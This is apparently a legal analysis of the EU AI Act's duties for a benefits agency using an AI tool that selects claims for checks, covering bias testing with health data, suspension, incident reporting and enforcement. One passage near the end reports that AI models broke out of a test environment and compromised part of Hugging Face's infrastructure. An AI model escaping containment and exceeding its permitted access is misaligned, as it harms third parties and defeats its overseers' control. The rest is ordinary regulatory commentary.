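### Testing for bias with sensitive data

The agency can find out whether a new model singles out disabled people only if it knows which applicants are disabled. That is health data, which the GDPR protects especially strictly. Article 4a lets the agency use such data to test for bias, but only "exceptionally" and where strictly necessary. The bias must be of a kind likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The European Parliament and Council also set these conditions:

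- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively;
- technical measures limit re-use and protect the data, for instance by replacing names with codes;
- only authorised people have access, and the agency documents that access;
- no other party receives or sees the data;
- the agency deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first;
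- the agency's data protection records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

Article 4a was not postponed with the high-risk duties, so an agency can already rely on it. It also covers systems that are not high-risk, so the agency does not have to argue about how its system is classified. Because the processing must be strictly necessary, a replay test after each new model is probably easier to justify than routine monthly analysis of everyone's health records.

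A replay test also avoids the problem of small numbers. The agency can replay 500 applications from disabled people and 500 from other applicants, all taken from its files, instead of waiting five months for 490 new applications from disabled people. If the new model selects 40 disabled applicants whom the old model did not, and no longer selects 10 whom the old model did, while the changes among the other applicants roughly cancel out, the new model has made the tool harsher on disabled people.

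If the tool runs on the vendor's servers, the agency has to keep the disability records from the vendor. It can send the applications labelled with codes, get back the results from both versions, and match them with the records in-house. The applications may mention illnesses, but the vendor already processes that text to run the tool, under whatever legal basis covers the tool's normal use. The agency can then give the vendor the totals if the groups are large enough that nobody can recognise an individual.

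The duty to delete the data causes more difficulty. Once the agency has corrected a bias, it must delete the sensitive data it used, although it will want to repeat the test when it gets a new model. This may not matter much for disability, because a benefits agency often needs that information to decide the claim and keeps it in the case file. It usually has no such reason to record ethnic origin. To test for ethnic bias, it would have to ask applicants, and Article 4a does not oblige them to answer.

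## When must a public body stop using the system?

Under Article 26(5), the benefits agency must suspend use of the system once it has "reason to consider" that using it according to the instructions may result in the system presenting a risk. The agency cannot wait for statistical proof once it has such a reason. It must also inform the vendor or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay.

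The Act requires the agency to send the notices "without undue delay" but sets no time limit for suspending use of the system. The sensible reading is that the agency must suspend use as soon as it has reason to think the system may present a risk, because every further day exposes new applicants to that risk. Police forces have the same duty but may withhold sensitive operational data.

### What counts as a risk

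Article 26(5) takes the meaning of "risk" from Article 79(1), which refers to the EU's general market surveillance law, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020. Article 3(18) of that law defines risk as the probability that a hazard causes harm combined with the severity of the harm (EUR-Lex, 2024). Under Article 3(19), a product presents a risk if it could harm people or other protected interests more than is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose or in foreseeable use. The AI Act narrows this to risks to people's health, safety or fundamental rights (European Commission, *Article 79*). So if the new model only misses errors and the agency pays out too much, the agency loses money but has no duty to suspend use.

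The harm must also go beyond what is "reasonable and acceptable". At release, 70% of the selected files contained no error, so 140 people a month went through checks that found nothing. The vendor declared this error rate and the agency accepted it, so those checks alone hardly amount to a risk in this sense. Harm well beyond that level is a risk, and so is harm that falls mainly on disabled people.

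Harm to fundamental rights is hard to express as a probability. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, argue that the Act implies a "severity-first" approach and point out that any probability depends on which event one counts. Suppose the new model wrongly delays 60 people a month, and each has a 1% chance of losing their home. The chance that at least one of the 60 loses a home is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or 45%, in the first month.

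An agency that wants to keep its tool will prefer the 1% figure. Gasiola and colleagues use the term "risk hacking" for manipulating the measurement of risk to avoid regulation. They are mainly concerned with how companies classify their systems, but an agency deciding whether to suspend its tool has the same temptation. It could say that the 40 additional applicants from the charity for disabled people are only 2% of all applicants, even if they are most of the charity's clients that month.

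### How much suspicion is enough?

The wording suggests a low threshold for suspension. Deployers must suspend use once they have reason to think it "may" result in a risk, whereas the same paragraph requires them to report a serious incident once they "have identified" one. The market surveillance authority must evaluate a system only when it has "sufficient reason" to consider that the system presents a risk, so the agency may have to stop using the system before the authority has to investigate.

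The test is also objective. If the agency's figures show that the charity's clients account for most of the increase, the agency has a reason to suspend even if no manager has read the figures. In *The Law of Stop*, a study of how law provides for halting dangerous technology, Perez (2026), a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, calls the trigger "self-judging" because the deployer decides whether the threshold has been crossed and relies on instructions that the provider wrote. That is true at the time of the decision, but an authority or court can later find that the agency had reason to suspend and did not. Perez also writes that the duty gives deployers no independent means of finding risks. This overstates the problem for a benefits agency, which can look for risks in its own case files and complaints, and often in the logs as well.

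The best argument for a low threshold is that the system can harm many people before the agency confirms a problem. Confirming a rise among disabled applicants can take nearly five months. If the tool wrongly selects 40 of the charity's clients every month, nearly 200 people will have waited by then. Paying them later would not restore a tenancy lost in the meantime.

The argument for caution is that suspension can hurt people too. Suppose a different tool approves 1,500 simple claims a month. If officials need an hour for each claim, switching it off creates 1,500 hours of work a month, enough for ten full-time officials, and people who would have been paid at once have to wait. Officials may also be no fairer than the tool. An official who distrusts repeated sentences could pick out the same charity's clients by hand, and an agency that has never measured its officials' choices can't assume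 they are fairer.

This argument is much weaker for the benefits tool, which only chooses whom to check. Without it, applications can go straight through the ordinary procedure, and the main harm is missed errors. Suppose the old model's 200 selected files contained 60 errors, and 2% of the other 1,800 files also contained one. That makes 96 errors in 2,000 applications, of which a random sample of 200 would catch about 10. A month without the tool would therefore leave about 50 more errors undetected, a real but mostly financial loss.

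Article 26(5) has no exception for agencies that would find a suspension expensive. Gasiola and colleagues treat the burden on public bodies as one that legislators weighed when they set the duties, which suggests that an agency cannot weigh it again to avoid complying. Harm to people left unpaid by a suspension is different because it affects what level of risk is acceptable for the tool's purpose. Even then, preparing a substitute is usually better than continuing to use the tool.

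Some weak evidence suggests that people stop harmful systems too rarely. Perez had two language models classify reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents analysed, nothing stopped the system. Because the database collects harms, it will miss many cases in which someone stopped a system in time, so 80% is probably too high for AI failures in general. For harms such as biased risk scoring, Perez found that the main obstacle was a lack of clear legal authority to stop the system. Article 26(5) removes that obstacle for the benefits agency, but the agency may still lack the evidence or the willingness to act.

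The Commission has not yet explained the threshold. Its guidelines on Article 26 will have to pay particular attention to the needs of local public authorities, under the new Article 96 adopted by the European Parliament and Council. Until they appear, the agency could work with something like this:

| What the agency knows | Must it suspend? |
|---|---|
| The vendor reports a new model version | No, but it should ask for the results of a replay test |
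| The share selected rises from 10% to 13% | Not for this reason alone, but officials should look at once at which applicants the tool now selects |
| After a month, 24% of selected files contain an error instead of 30% | Probably not, since chance could explain the fall |
| The tool newly selects 40 clients of a charity for disabled people | Yes, unless the agency quickly finds a harmless explanation |
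| A tenant faces eviction while waiting for a check | It should deal with that claim immediately, and suspend if the new model is likely to put others in the same position |

### If the agency did not follow the instructions

The duty to suspend in Article 26(5) refers to use "in accordance with the instructions". Suppose the instructions limit the tool to new applications, but the agency also runs it on existing claimants, and it wrongly selects hundreds of them. Read literally, the article does not require a suspension, because the harm came from a use that the instructions did not allow.

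The phrase makes more sense as an extension of the duty, so that an agency cannot defend using a harmful tool by showing that it followed the instructions. Otherwise, an agency that broke the instructions would have more freedom to continue, which would be absurd. In any case, an agency that breaks the instructions is already in breach of Article 26(1) and has to end the forbidden use. If it has changed the tool's purpose, it has probably become the provider and has the stricter duties of Article 20.

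The vendor cannot dismiss the problem as misuse either. Article 16 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* requires authorities to act on products that cause problems in conditions "which can be reasonably foreseen", as well as in their intended use. A vendor can easily foresee that a benefits office will try a tool designed for new applicants on old ones.

In practice, the agency should ask whether the harm would continue if it went back to following the instructions. If the new model also treats new applicants from the charity unfairly, the duty to suspend clearly applies. If the agency can't tell, it should suspend the tool for all applicants while it finds out.

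### Is going back to the old model a suspension?

Article 26(5) requires the agency to suspend the use of "that system". If the vendor's update to a new model was a substantial modification, the updated version legally counts as a new system. The agency stops using the new system when the vendor restores the old model, and the old system still has its conformity assessment. If the update was not substantial, both versions are the same system, so on a strict reading an agency that continues with the old model has not suspended use of the system.

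The strict reading would oddly allow a return to the old model after a major change but not after a minor one. The purpose of the rule is to end people's exposure to the risk, and returning to the old model does that if the new one caused the harm. Perez describes a similar approach in the AI Kill Switch Act, an American bill that Congress has not passed. The bill lists moving to a backup system or an earlier version among the measures that the government should consider requiring.

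Restoring the old model will not fix the problem if something else caused it, such as a new application form that could confuse both models. The safest order is to suspend the system, have the vendor restore the old model, rerun the charity's applications through it, and then resume use. With a prepared set of test cases, this could take only a day or two. The agency should still notify the vendor and the authority, because the duty to inform them arises from the risk and remains after the risk is removed.

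A partial suspension is harder to justify. If the agency exempted only the charity's clients, it would have to know that the fault affects nobody else. If the tool penalises repeated sentences, it may also penalise people who copied an answer from an advice website. A better compromise is to keep the tool running without showing its selections to officials or acting on them. The agency would still collect data for comparison without delaying anyone, but it should agree this with the authority because the tool would still be processing applications.

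### What the vendor must do next

Under Article 20, as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a vendor that becomes aware that its tool presents a risk must immediately investigate the causes with the agency that reported the risk. The vendor must also inform the authority, in particular about any breach of the Act and any corrective action it has taken.

If the vendor has reason to think the tool does not comply with the Act, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the tool, as appropriate. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers products that customers already have. For the benefits tool, correction might mean restoring the old model or instructing the new one to ignore repeated sentences. The vendor must then inform the other eleven agencies that use the tool.

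That may be delayed if the vendor disputes that anything is wrong, and Article 26(5) does not require the first agency to warn the others in the meantime. If each of them receives similar applications from a charity, the tool could wrongly select another 440 people a month while the vendor investigates. The first agency can phone its counterparts, and the contract should not forbid this.

### What the authority can order

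Under Article 79, a market surveillance authority with sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk must check whether the system meets all the Act's requirements. It must pay particular attention to risks to vulnerable groups and, where fundamental rights are at risk, involve the bodies that protect them. If it finds a breach, it must order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system within no more than 15 working days. The operator must then correct every affected system it has supplied in the EU. If the operator does not do enough, the authority must itself restrict, prohibit, withdraw or recall the system on its national market.

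A tool can also present a risk without breaching the Act. Perez explains that in this case, Article 82 lets the authority require measures that remove the risk.

Perez argues that the Act leaves it to private actors to stop a running system, and that the authorities have power only over its presence on the market. This does not fit the benefits case well. The deployer there is a public body, and the Act's definition of "operator" includes deployers, so the authority can address an order to the agency as well as to the vendor. As Perez acknowledges in a footnote, a recall can also consist of taking a system out of service or disabling its use, so the authority can in effect have the tool switched off.

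These powers are slow, however. The 15 working days begin only after the evaluation, for which Article 79 sets no deadline. If the evaluation takes three months and the vendor then uses the full 15 days, the tool will have wrongly selected nearly 150 of the charity's clients. Perez proposes that when a deployer provides credible evidence, the authority should have to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision within a fixed period. That would be a useful change, because at present only the agency or the vendor can stop the tool quickly.

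The authority may also have to wait for the AI Office. If one company makes both the tool and the underlying model, the European Parliament and Council have made the AI Office solely responsible for supervising the company, while national authorities still supervise the agency that uses the tool. A national authority can ask the AI Office to look into the company, but the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers.

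Article 79 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*, and the Omnibus did not change it. But the requirements an authority would check a benefits tool against do not apply until December 2027.

### Who decides when to start again?

Perez finds no instrument that specifies who may authorise a return to service or on what evidence. Article 26(5) specifies neither, but it implies that the agency may resume use once it no longer has reason to think that the tool presents a risk. If the agency resumes earlier, it breaches the duty to suspend use. It needs no permission to resume unless the authority has ordered measures under Article 79 or 82.

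Aviation has a clearer procedure. In March 2019, after two crashes, the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX without setting a date for its return. It lifted the ban in November 2020, after specifying the corrections each aircraft needed before flying again. Perez notes that the return required removing the danger but not completing the accident investigation.

The agency can set conditions in the same way. It could require that in a replay test the tool selects the charity's clients no more often than applicants in similar circumstances. If the old model passes, the agency can go back to it before anyone knows why the new one failed. The official who approves the restart should not be the manager judged on recovered payments. Although the Act does not require this, the agency should send the test results to the authority a week before the restart. It should then use the tool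 on a few hundred applications before returning to normal.

### What a fallback plan needs

A badly planned stop can also cause harm. In July 2013, firefighters in Quebec put out a fire on a parked oil train and shut down its locomotive, as railway instructions directed. Perez recounts that the shutdown left no engine running to supply air to the brakes. The train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where it derailed and exploded, killing 47 people.

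Article 14 requires that officials be able to halt a high-risk system "in a safe state", but the Act does not define one. The benefits agency's payment software waits for a result from the tool, so stopping the tool could hold up all 2,000 applications and delay far more people than the faulty model did. For the agency, a safe state is one in which applications still go to an official, without a result from the tool.

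Switching off the tool also does not help the people it has already selected. Up to 260 files may be waiting for a check. Officials should keep a file in the queue only if there is a reason to check it that is unrelated to the tool's selection, such as a missing payslip, and remove the rest.

The agency should therefore decide the following in advance:

- which official can order a suspension, and who can do so when that official is away;
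- which figures or complaints require that official to decide the same day;
- how officials will choose files without the tool, preferably at random, which avoids their own biases;
- which claims come first if staff cannot handle them all, for example those from people facing eviction;
- who saves the logs and asks the vendor to keep both model versions available;
- what the tool must achieve before the agency uses it again.

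Perez proposes a legal duty on essential services to maintain a defined minimum during an AI failure, and finds no such duty in existing law. But public bodies already have duties that come close to this. A benefits agency must still decide claims when its software fails. Its impact assessment under Article 27 also has to describe what it will do if a risk materialises, so the fallback plan belongs in that assessment.

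The agency also needs the vendor's agreement that it may suspend the tool without paying a penalty or losing technical support. It should rehearse the plan, perhaps by working without the tool for one day a year, because officials who joined after the agency adopted the tool may never have chosen files any other way.

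## When is a changed output a serious incident?

The agency has to suspend the benefits tool as soon as it has reason to suspect a risk. A *serious incident* requires more, because someone must already have suffered harm. Article 3(49), which the Omnibus did not change, defines it as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- death or serious harm to a person's health;
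- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A changed output meets only the first half of this definition. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour as examples of incidents or malfunctions. A system also malfunctions if it fails to reach the performance stated in its technical documentation. The rise in selections from 10% to 13% could therefore be an incident. If the share of selected files with errors really fell from the declared 30% to 24%, that would be a malfunction. The vendor has to report either one under Article 73 only if it leads to one of the four harms.

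### Why the third harm matters most to public bodies

When a system for benefits, policing or asylum goes wrong, it usually treats people unlawfully without injuring them or damaging their property. Someone who waits three months for housing benefit may suffer badly, but the draft guidance on property harm mainly covers things that are too damaged to use. The delay counts as harm to health only if it has grave effects, such as a hospital stay or a serious psychological illness.

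Some providers have to report only the third harm, infringements of fundamental rights. Article 73(9) applies this limit to Annex III systems whose providers already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. The European Commission's draft extends it to central government bodies that must report disruptions under EU law on critical services or cybersecurity. A ministry that develops its own tool may therefore have to report only these infringements under the AI Act. However, the word "equivalent" should limit this exception, because no one would learn from a report about a computer failure that an applicant has died.

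The third harm depends on which EU obligation the agency or vendor has infringed. The Racial Equality Directive (2000/43/EC) bans discrimination on grounds of racial or ethnic origin in both social protection and work, but the equivalent directive on disability (2000/78/EC) covers work and not benefits. If the new model singles out the charity's disabled clients, the agency would have to rely on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which binds national authorities only when they implement EU law, or on the GDPR's requirement to process personal data fairly. Both arguments are reasonable, but the case is less certain than one about an ethnic minority, even if the applicants suffer just as much.

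### Does the infringement have to be large?

Under the definition, harm to health, infrastructure, property or the environment must be "serious", but an infringement of fundamental rights need not be. The European Commission nevertheless proposes that providers report only infringements that significantly interfere with Charter rights "on a large scale". It argues that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. Its examples of reportable infringements include a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender, and a credit-scoring system that excludes people whose names come from a certain region.

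A literal reading would be very broad. The GDPR protects a fundamental right, so if the benefits tool misread one address and the agency sent a letter to the wrong person, the vendor might have to file a report within 15 days.

But the large-scale condition in the draft guidance is not in the Act, and guidance cannot add it. The draft quotes OECD definitions that distinguish an "AI incident" from a "serious AI incident" and require a *serious* violation of human rights only for the second. EU legislators used the term "serious incident" but left "serious" out of the item on fundamental rights, which suggests that they meant to set a lower threshold there.

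The draft also supports two readings. One of its examples of indirect harm is a single person refused a loan because a credit-scoring system wrongly marks them as unreliable. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) treats this and similar examples as a sign that the Commission wants a broad reporting duty.

For local authorities, a better test than "large scale" would be whether the infringement is likely to recur. Scale is a poor test because, in a town with 200 applications a month, a tool could select every applicant from a small minority and still affect only five people. A tool might misread an address only once, but a model that flags applicants because of their surnames will do so every month until someone corrects it.

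The table applies both readings to the benefits tool.

| What the agency or vendor knows | Literal reading of the Act | Commission's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Selections rise from 10% to 13%, with no pattern among those selected | Not a serious incident | Not a serious incident |
| The tool selects one applicant because of a foreign surname | Serious incident | Probably not, unless others are affected |
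| The tool wrongly selects 40 people a month from one ethnic minority | Serious incident | Probably a serious incident, but "large scale" has no definition |
| The tool wrongly selects 40 disabled people a month | Depends on which EU obligation applies | The same uncertainty, and the question of scale |
| An applicant dies after a wrongly delayed payment | Serious incident if the tool contributed to the death | Serious incident if the tool contributed to the death |

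As of early December 2026, 16 months after the deadline in Article 73, the Commission does not appear to have published its final guidance on incident reporting. It consulted on a draft until 7 November 2025, and Interoperable Europe, an EU portal for public administrations, includes incident reporting among the Commission's planned guidance topics for 2026. Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, still lists the guidance as a draft. It also says providers of Annex III systems must report from 2 December 2027, which supports the later of the two possible starting dates for Article 73.

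### When an official makes the decision

The benefits tool selects an application, and an official checks it while the applicant waits. Because the tool never refuses a claim, the vendor might argue that the official caused the harm.

This argument largely fails because the Act's definition of a serious incident includes harm that an AI system causes indirectly. In one of the European Commission's examples, a system analyses a medical image incorrectly, a doctor relies on the analysis and the patient receives the wrong treatment. In another, a recruitment system discards qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only those who remain. The system has still caused the harm even if the employer never sees the rejected applications.

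The draft's test is whether the harm would probably not have occurred without the incident or malfunction. Suppose 200 applicants a month belong to an ethnic minority. The old model selected 20 of them for a check, and the new one selects 60. If the applicants are otherwise similar, the old model would have selected at most 20 of those 60, so at least 40 (67%) face a check because of the new model. For any one of the 60, the new model is therefore more likely than not to be the cause of the check.

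The overall rise doesn't support the same conclusion. The tool now selects 260 people instead of 200, so the new model may account for only 60 of the 260, or 23%. One of the 260 applicants can't use these totals to show that the old model would not have selected them. A replay test can check this for each person if the old model is still available.

The Commission would exclude harm caused by unexpected use or unexpected user errors. If an official confused two applicants with the same name, the vendor would not have to report the resulting harm. But vendors can expect busy officials to trust the tool too much, so an official's failure to overrule a bad selection should not count as an unexpected error.

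### Who must tell whom, and by when

An agency that has identified a serious incident must immediately inform the vendor, then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. The European Commission's draft interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours.

The vendor then has to report to the authority in each member state where the incident occurred. Under Article 73, it must do so as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The latest dates, counted from when it becomes aware of the incident, are:

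- 15 days in most cases;
- 10 days if someone has died, and a suspected causal link is enough;
- 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

A *widespread infringement* affects people in several countries, for example when the same operator follows the same unlawful practice in at least three member states at the same time (Article 3(61)). In the European Commission's view, the two-day limit applies only if the infringement is also a serious incident.

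Under the Act, these periods start when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. The reference to the deployer more plausibly covers cases in which the agency has to report in the vendor's place, but it could mean that the vendor's period starts when the agency learns of the incident, even if the agency tells nobody for two weeks. A cautious vendor will therefore count from the earlier date and require prompt notice in its contract with the agency.

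A vendor that does not yet have all the facts can send an incomplete first report and complete it later, and the Act sets no deadline for the complete report. Latham & Watkins describe the Commission's draft report form as extensive, so this option will matter in practice.

Spain's Guide 14, which AESIA published with its guide on monitoring plans, advises providers to prepare for incidents in advance. According to a summary on Mondaq, providers should make reporting part of their quality management system, set up a channel for messages from deployers, and know which EU laws protect fundamental rights. If the vendor's engineers don't know those laws, they might notice the higher share of minority applicants but treat it as an ordinary fault.

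### If the vendor does not answer

If the agency cannot reach the vendor, Article 26(5) applies Article 73 to the agency, with the necessary adjustments, so the agency has to file the report itself. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, a vendor would count as unreachable if it does not answer within 24 hours. The second item under this heading in the draft is empty, so the final version may add other cases.

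The 24-hour rule is strict for a small vendor with no weekend staff. If an agency sends a message on Friday evening and the vendor hasn't answered by Saturday evening, the reporting duty could pass to the agency. It's unclear whether the duty returns to the vendor on Monday, or whether an automatic reply counts as an answer. The agency can avoid the problem by agreeing on an emergency number with the vendor and, if nobody answers, sending the authority a short first report.

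Article 26(5) requires an agency to inform the authority of a serious incident whether or not it can reach the provider. The agency takes on the provider's full report and investigation only if the provider is unreachable. Mondaq's summary of Guide 14 describes deployers as having to notify the authorities when they cannot contact the provider, but this should not be read as limiting the duty to that case.

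The agency can carry out only part of that investigation. It can save the case files, count the people affected and stop using the tool. It can't correct the model or inspect the vendor's instructions to it.

### Investigating without destroying the evidence

After reporting, the vendor must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, its investigation must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission lists software updates, configuration changes, overwritten training data and modified logs as changes to watch for.

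Restoring the old model is such a change. The vendor could argue that it is a correction and not part of the investigation, but it does not need to, because Article 73 requires it only to inform the authorities first, not to wait for permission. The vendor can save the logs, settings and test results, notify the authority and restore the old model on the same day. If the agency merely stops using the tool, it does not alter the system.

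The ban applies to the vendor, as provider of the high-risk system, so the upstream supplier can still destroy evidence. The supplier could replace the faulty model with a newer one while the vendor is investigating, and the vendor could not then repeat the selections that caused the harm. The vendor's agreement with the supplier should therefore require the supplier to keep the faulty model available, at least for testing, once the vendor reports an incident.

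### The benefits tool in spring 2029

Suppose the vendor sells the tool to agencies in four countries, and the upstream supplier replaces the model on 14 March 2029. In this version of the example, the new model singles out an ethnic minority.

| Date | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | The new model starts work | No report under Article 73 |
| 2 May | The vendor sees that the tool selected 260 people in April | The vendor investigates; there is no evidence of a serious incident |
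| 14 May | An association complains that many members of the minority face checks, and the agency's files support this | The agency suspends the tool and informs the vendor and the authority of a possible risk |
| 4 June | A replay test and manual checks show that the new model wrongly selects members of the minority | The agency has identified a serious incident and must immediately inform the vendor, then the distributor and the authority |
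| 5 June | The vendor receives the message | The 15-day limit expires on 20 June |
| 6 June | The vendor finds the same pattern in all four countries | This is probably a widespread infringement, so the two-day limit expires on 8 June |
| 8 June | The vendor sends an incomplete first report to all four authorities | Each authority must take appropriate measures by 15 June |

The agency usually does not record ethnic origin, so it needs volunteers for the test. It should use their applications from 2028, before the model changed. If it used recent applications, people whom the new model had selected would be more likely to volunteer, and the result would exaggerate the problem. Suppose the agency runs 200 of the 2028 applications through both models. The old model selects 20, and the new one selects the same 20 and 40 others. Officials check those 40 and find errors in four (10%), compared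 with 30% of selected files at release.

The low number of errors matters because the law allows some unequal effects. Under the Racial Equality Directive, a neutral practice that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. If officials had found errors in 16 of the 40 files (40%), the agency could have argued that the tool was finding real mistakes, although it would still have needed to ask how the tool treats other applicants with the same errors. But the agency can hardly justify extra checks that find fewer errors than usual.

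A vendor cannot wait for a court to establish an infringement before reporting it, because that would make the 15-day limit pointless. The report should state the facts and the suspected breach, but it need not admit liability.

The date on which the vendor became aware is also disputable. An authority could argue that it was 14 May, when the agency passed on the complaint, which would make the ordinary deadline 29 May. The draft guidance does not define awareness. For security incidents under the Cyber Resilience Act, the Commission's guidance requires a reasonable degree of certainty after an initial assessment, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Under that test, the date would more likely be 5 June, when the vendor received the agency's findings, provided that nobody had delayed the assessment. The vendor could have avoided this doubt by submitting a first report in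 May.

Whether the two-day limit applies is also uncertain. The European Commission's examples of collective interests harmed by a widespread infringement are environmental protection, public health and the functioning of democratic institutions. They don't include equal access to benefits, but the list is not exhaustive, and a whole minority shares that interest. The vendor loses little by meeting the shorter deadline.

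### When the report goes to the AI Office

The vendor in this example reports to national authorities because it built the tool on another company's model. If the same company, or companies in the same group, make both the model and the tool, Article 75(1a) instead requires the provider to report to the AI Office. The European Parliament and Council added this requirement in the Omnibus and kept the same time limits. If the model's supplier bought the vendor, future reports would go to the AI Office even though the tool had not changed.

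The exceptions include AI in products covered by Annex I, in critical infrastructure and in the administration of justice, as well as certain systems that police forces, border authorities or financial institutions provide. They do not include a benefits tool from a private company. The AI Office also supervises systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines, regardless of who made the underlying model.

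After receiving a report, the AI Office must promptly pass the relevant information to the market surveillance authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based, which may not be where the affected people live. If a company based in Ireland sells the tool to a German agency, Article 75(1a) requires the AI Office to inform the Irish authority but does not mention the German one. The agency should still inform the German authority under Article 26(5), but if it doesn't, that authority may learn of the incident late.

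The model's supplier may have a separate duty, because Article 55 requires suppliers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives a 15-day limit for reporting infringements of fundamental rights, then updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Article 73 sets no timetable for follow-up reports. One would help the vendor of the benefits tool, because an open-ended investigation can leave applicants without an explanation for months.

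### Criticism of the threshold

Consultation respondents criticised the draft guidelines for assuming that an incident involves one system failing once. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, say that the draft overlooks harm that builds up over several events or arises when systems react to each other. They cite pricing algorithms in the German fuel market, which pushed prices up without explicit agreement. They want the guidelines to recognise that interactions between systems can cause unexpected behaviour.

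Something similar could happen at the benefits agency. The tool that scans letters might start to misread accented names, and the benefits tool might treat the misread names as contradictions. Each vendor could say that its system was working as designed. The words "directly or indirectly" in the definition are broad enough to cover both systems, so the Commission could answer much of this criticism by adding an example to the final guidance. It could also confirm that several small infringements with the same cause count as one incident.

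The official consultation form's "extremely short character limit" made detailed criticism difficult, so Pandit (2025) published a longer version of the AI Accountability Lab's answers in *AIAL's comments for Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions Draft Guidance*.

### Will providers report too little?

The vendor decides whether its own product has caused a serious incident. A report can lead to a recall within days, and a vague threshold makes it easier for the vendor to decide against reporting. The people affected often cannot correct the vendor's decision. The European Commission acknowledges in its overview of the Act that it is often impossible to find out why a system made a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged in an application for public benefits.

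Fines are meant to counter this incentive. Latham & Watkins warn providers that failing to report can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but the legal basis is less clear than that suggests. Article 99(4), which sets these fines, lists the agency's duties under Article 26 but not the reporting duty in Article 73. A national authority may have to rely instead on the vendor's duty under Article 17 to have a reporting procedure, or on other penalties in national law. The European Parliament and Council expressly allow the AI Office to impose the same fines on companies it supervises for breaches that Article 99(4) does not list.

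A suspected risk already triggers other notices, which limits the damage the Commission's narrow reading would do. On 14 May the agency has to inform the authority even if the incident later turns out to be too small for Article 73. The vendor has a similar duty under Article 20 once it knows of the risk. But the narrow reading would remove the rest of the Article 73 procedure, which requires the authority to act within seven days, inform the bodies that protect fundamental rights and notify the Commission. An equality body might therefore never learn of an incident affecting five people in a small town.

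The debate about thresholds also covers the models themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required this incident to be reported but that future ones may fall outside the requirement.

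### Several reports about one event

Businesses' complaint about duplicate reports is strongest when an attack changes the output. Suppose the agency runs the benefits tool on its own servers, and an attacker alters it so that it selects more people from the minority and leaks their files. The vendor may have to send an early warning under the Cyber Resilience Act within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours, both through a platform run by the EU's cybersecurity agency. Mondaq reports that these duties have applied since 11 September 2026. The vendor must also report the discrimination under Article 73, while the agency notifies the data protection authority of the leak.

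The European Commission's draft reduces this overlap but does not remove it. It limits Article 73 reports to fundamental rights where other laws already impose equivalent reporting duties, as they do on certain financial firms and operators of critical infrastructure. For example, if an electricity company's AI system cut power mainly to poor districts, the company would report the outage under other laws and the discrimination under Article 73. The Commission has promised to explain the remaining overlaps later and asked for examples of them in the consultation.

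Some repetition is justified because the authorities need different facts. A cybersecurity team needs to know how the attacker got in, and an equality body needs to know whom the tool selected. The vendor could still write one account of the dates, the model version and the number of people affected, and attach it to every form.

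## Who can enforce the duties against a public authority?

If the benefits agency ignores the pattern among the charity's clients and keeps using the tool, another public body has to make it stop. For a benefits tool, that is normally the national market surveillance authority. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, the authority can monitor systems remotely, obtain a provider's documents, data sets and source code, demand corrections and impose penalties. Article 74(1) extends the EU's general market surveillance powers to deployers, so the authority can demand the agency's logs as well as the vendor's test results.

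### Which authority supervises whom

Article 74(8) sets stricter conditions for supervising high-risk systems in policing, migration, asylum, border control and the courts. A member state must give this task to its data protection authority or another equally independent body. Under the EU's data protection directive for law enforcement, the members of such a body take no outside instructions and serve for at least four years. The government can dismiss them early only for serious misconduct or if they are no longer fit for the job.

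Benefits tools are not on that list, although the state also supervises itself when it uses them. *Article 70*, as published by the European Commission, requires every supervisory authority to act independently and impartially, and its members to avoid anything incompatible with their duties. But it does not guarantee the members a fixed term, so one ministry could supervise an agency that belongs to another.

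For the EU's own institutions and agencies, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) takes the place of the national authorities, under Article 3(48) in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text. Under Article 100, the EDPS can fine those institutions and agencies up to €1.5 million for a banned practice and up to €750,000 for other breaches.

The AI Office has a role when one undertaking (a business together with its parent and sister companies) makes both the underlying model and the system. The table shows how these rules apply in five cases.

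| System | Who supervises the company | Who supervises the public body |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits tool built on another company's model | National market surveillance authority | National market surveillance authority |
| Benefits tool from the model's maker | AI Office | National market surveillance authority |
| Police tool bought from the model's maker | AI Office | Authority named under Article 74(8) |
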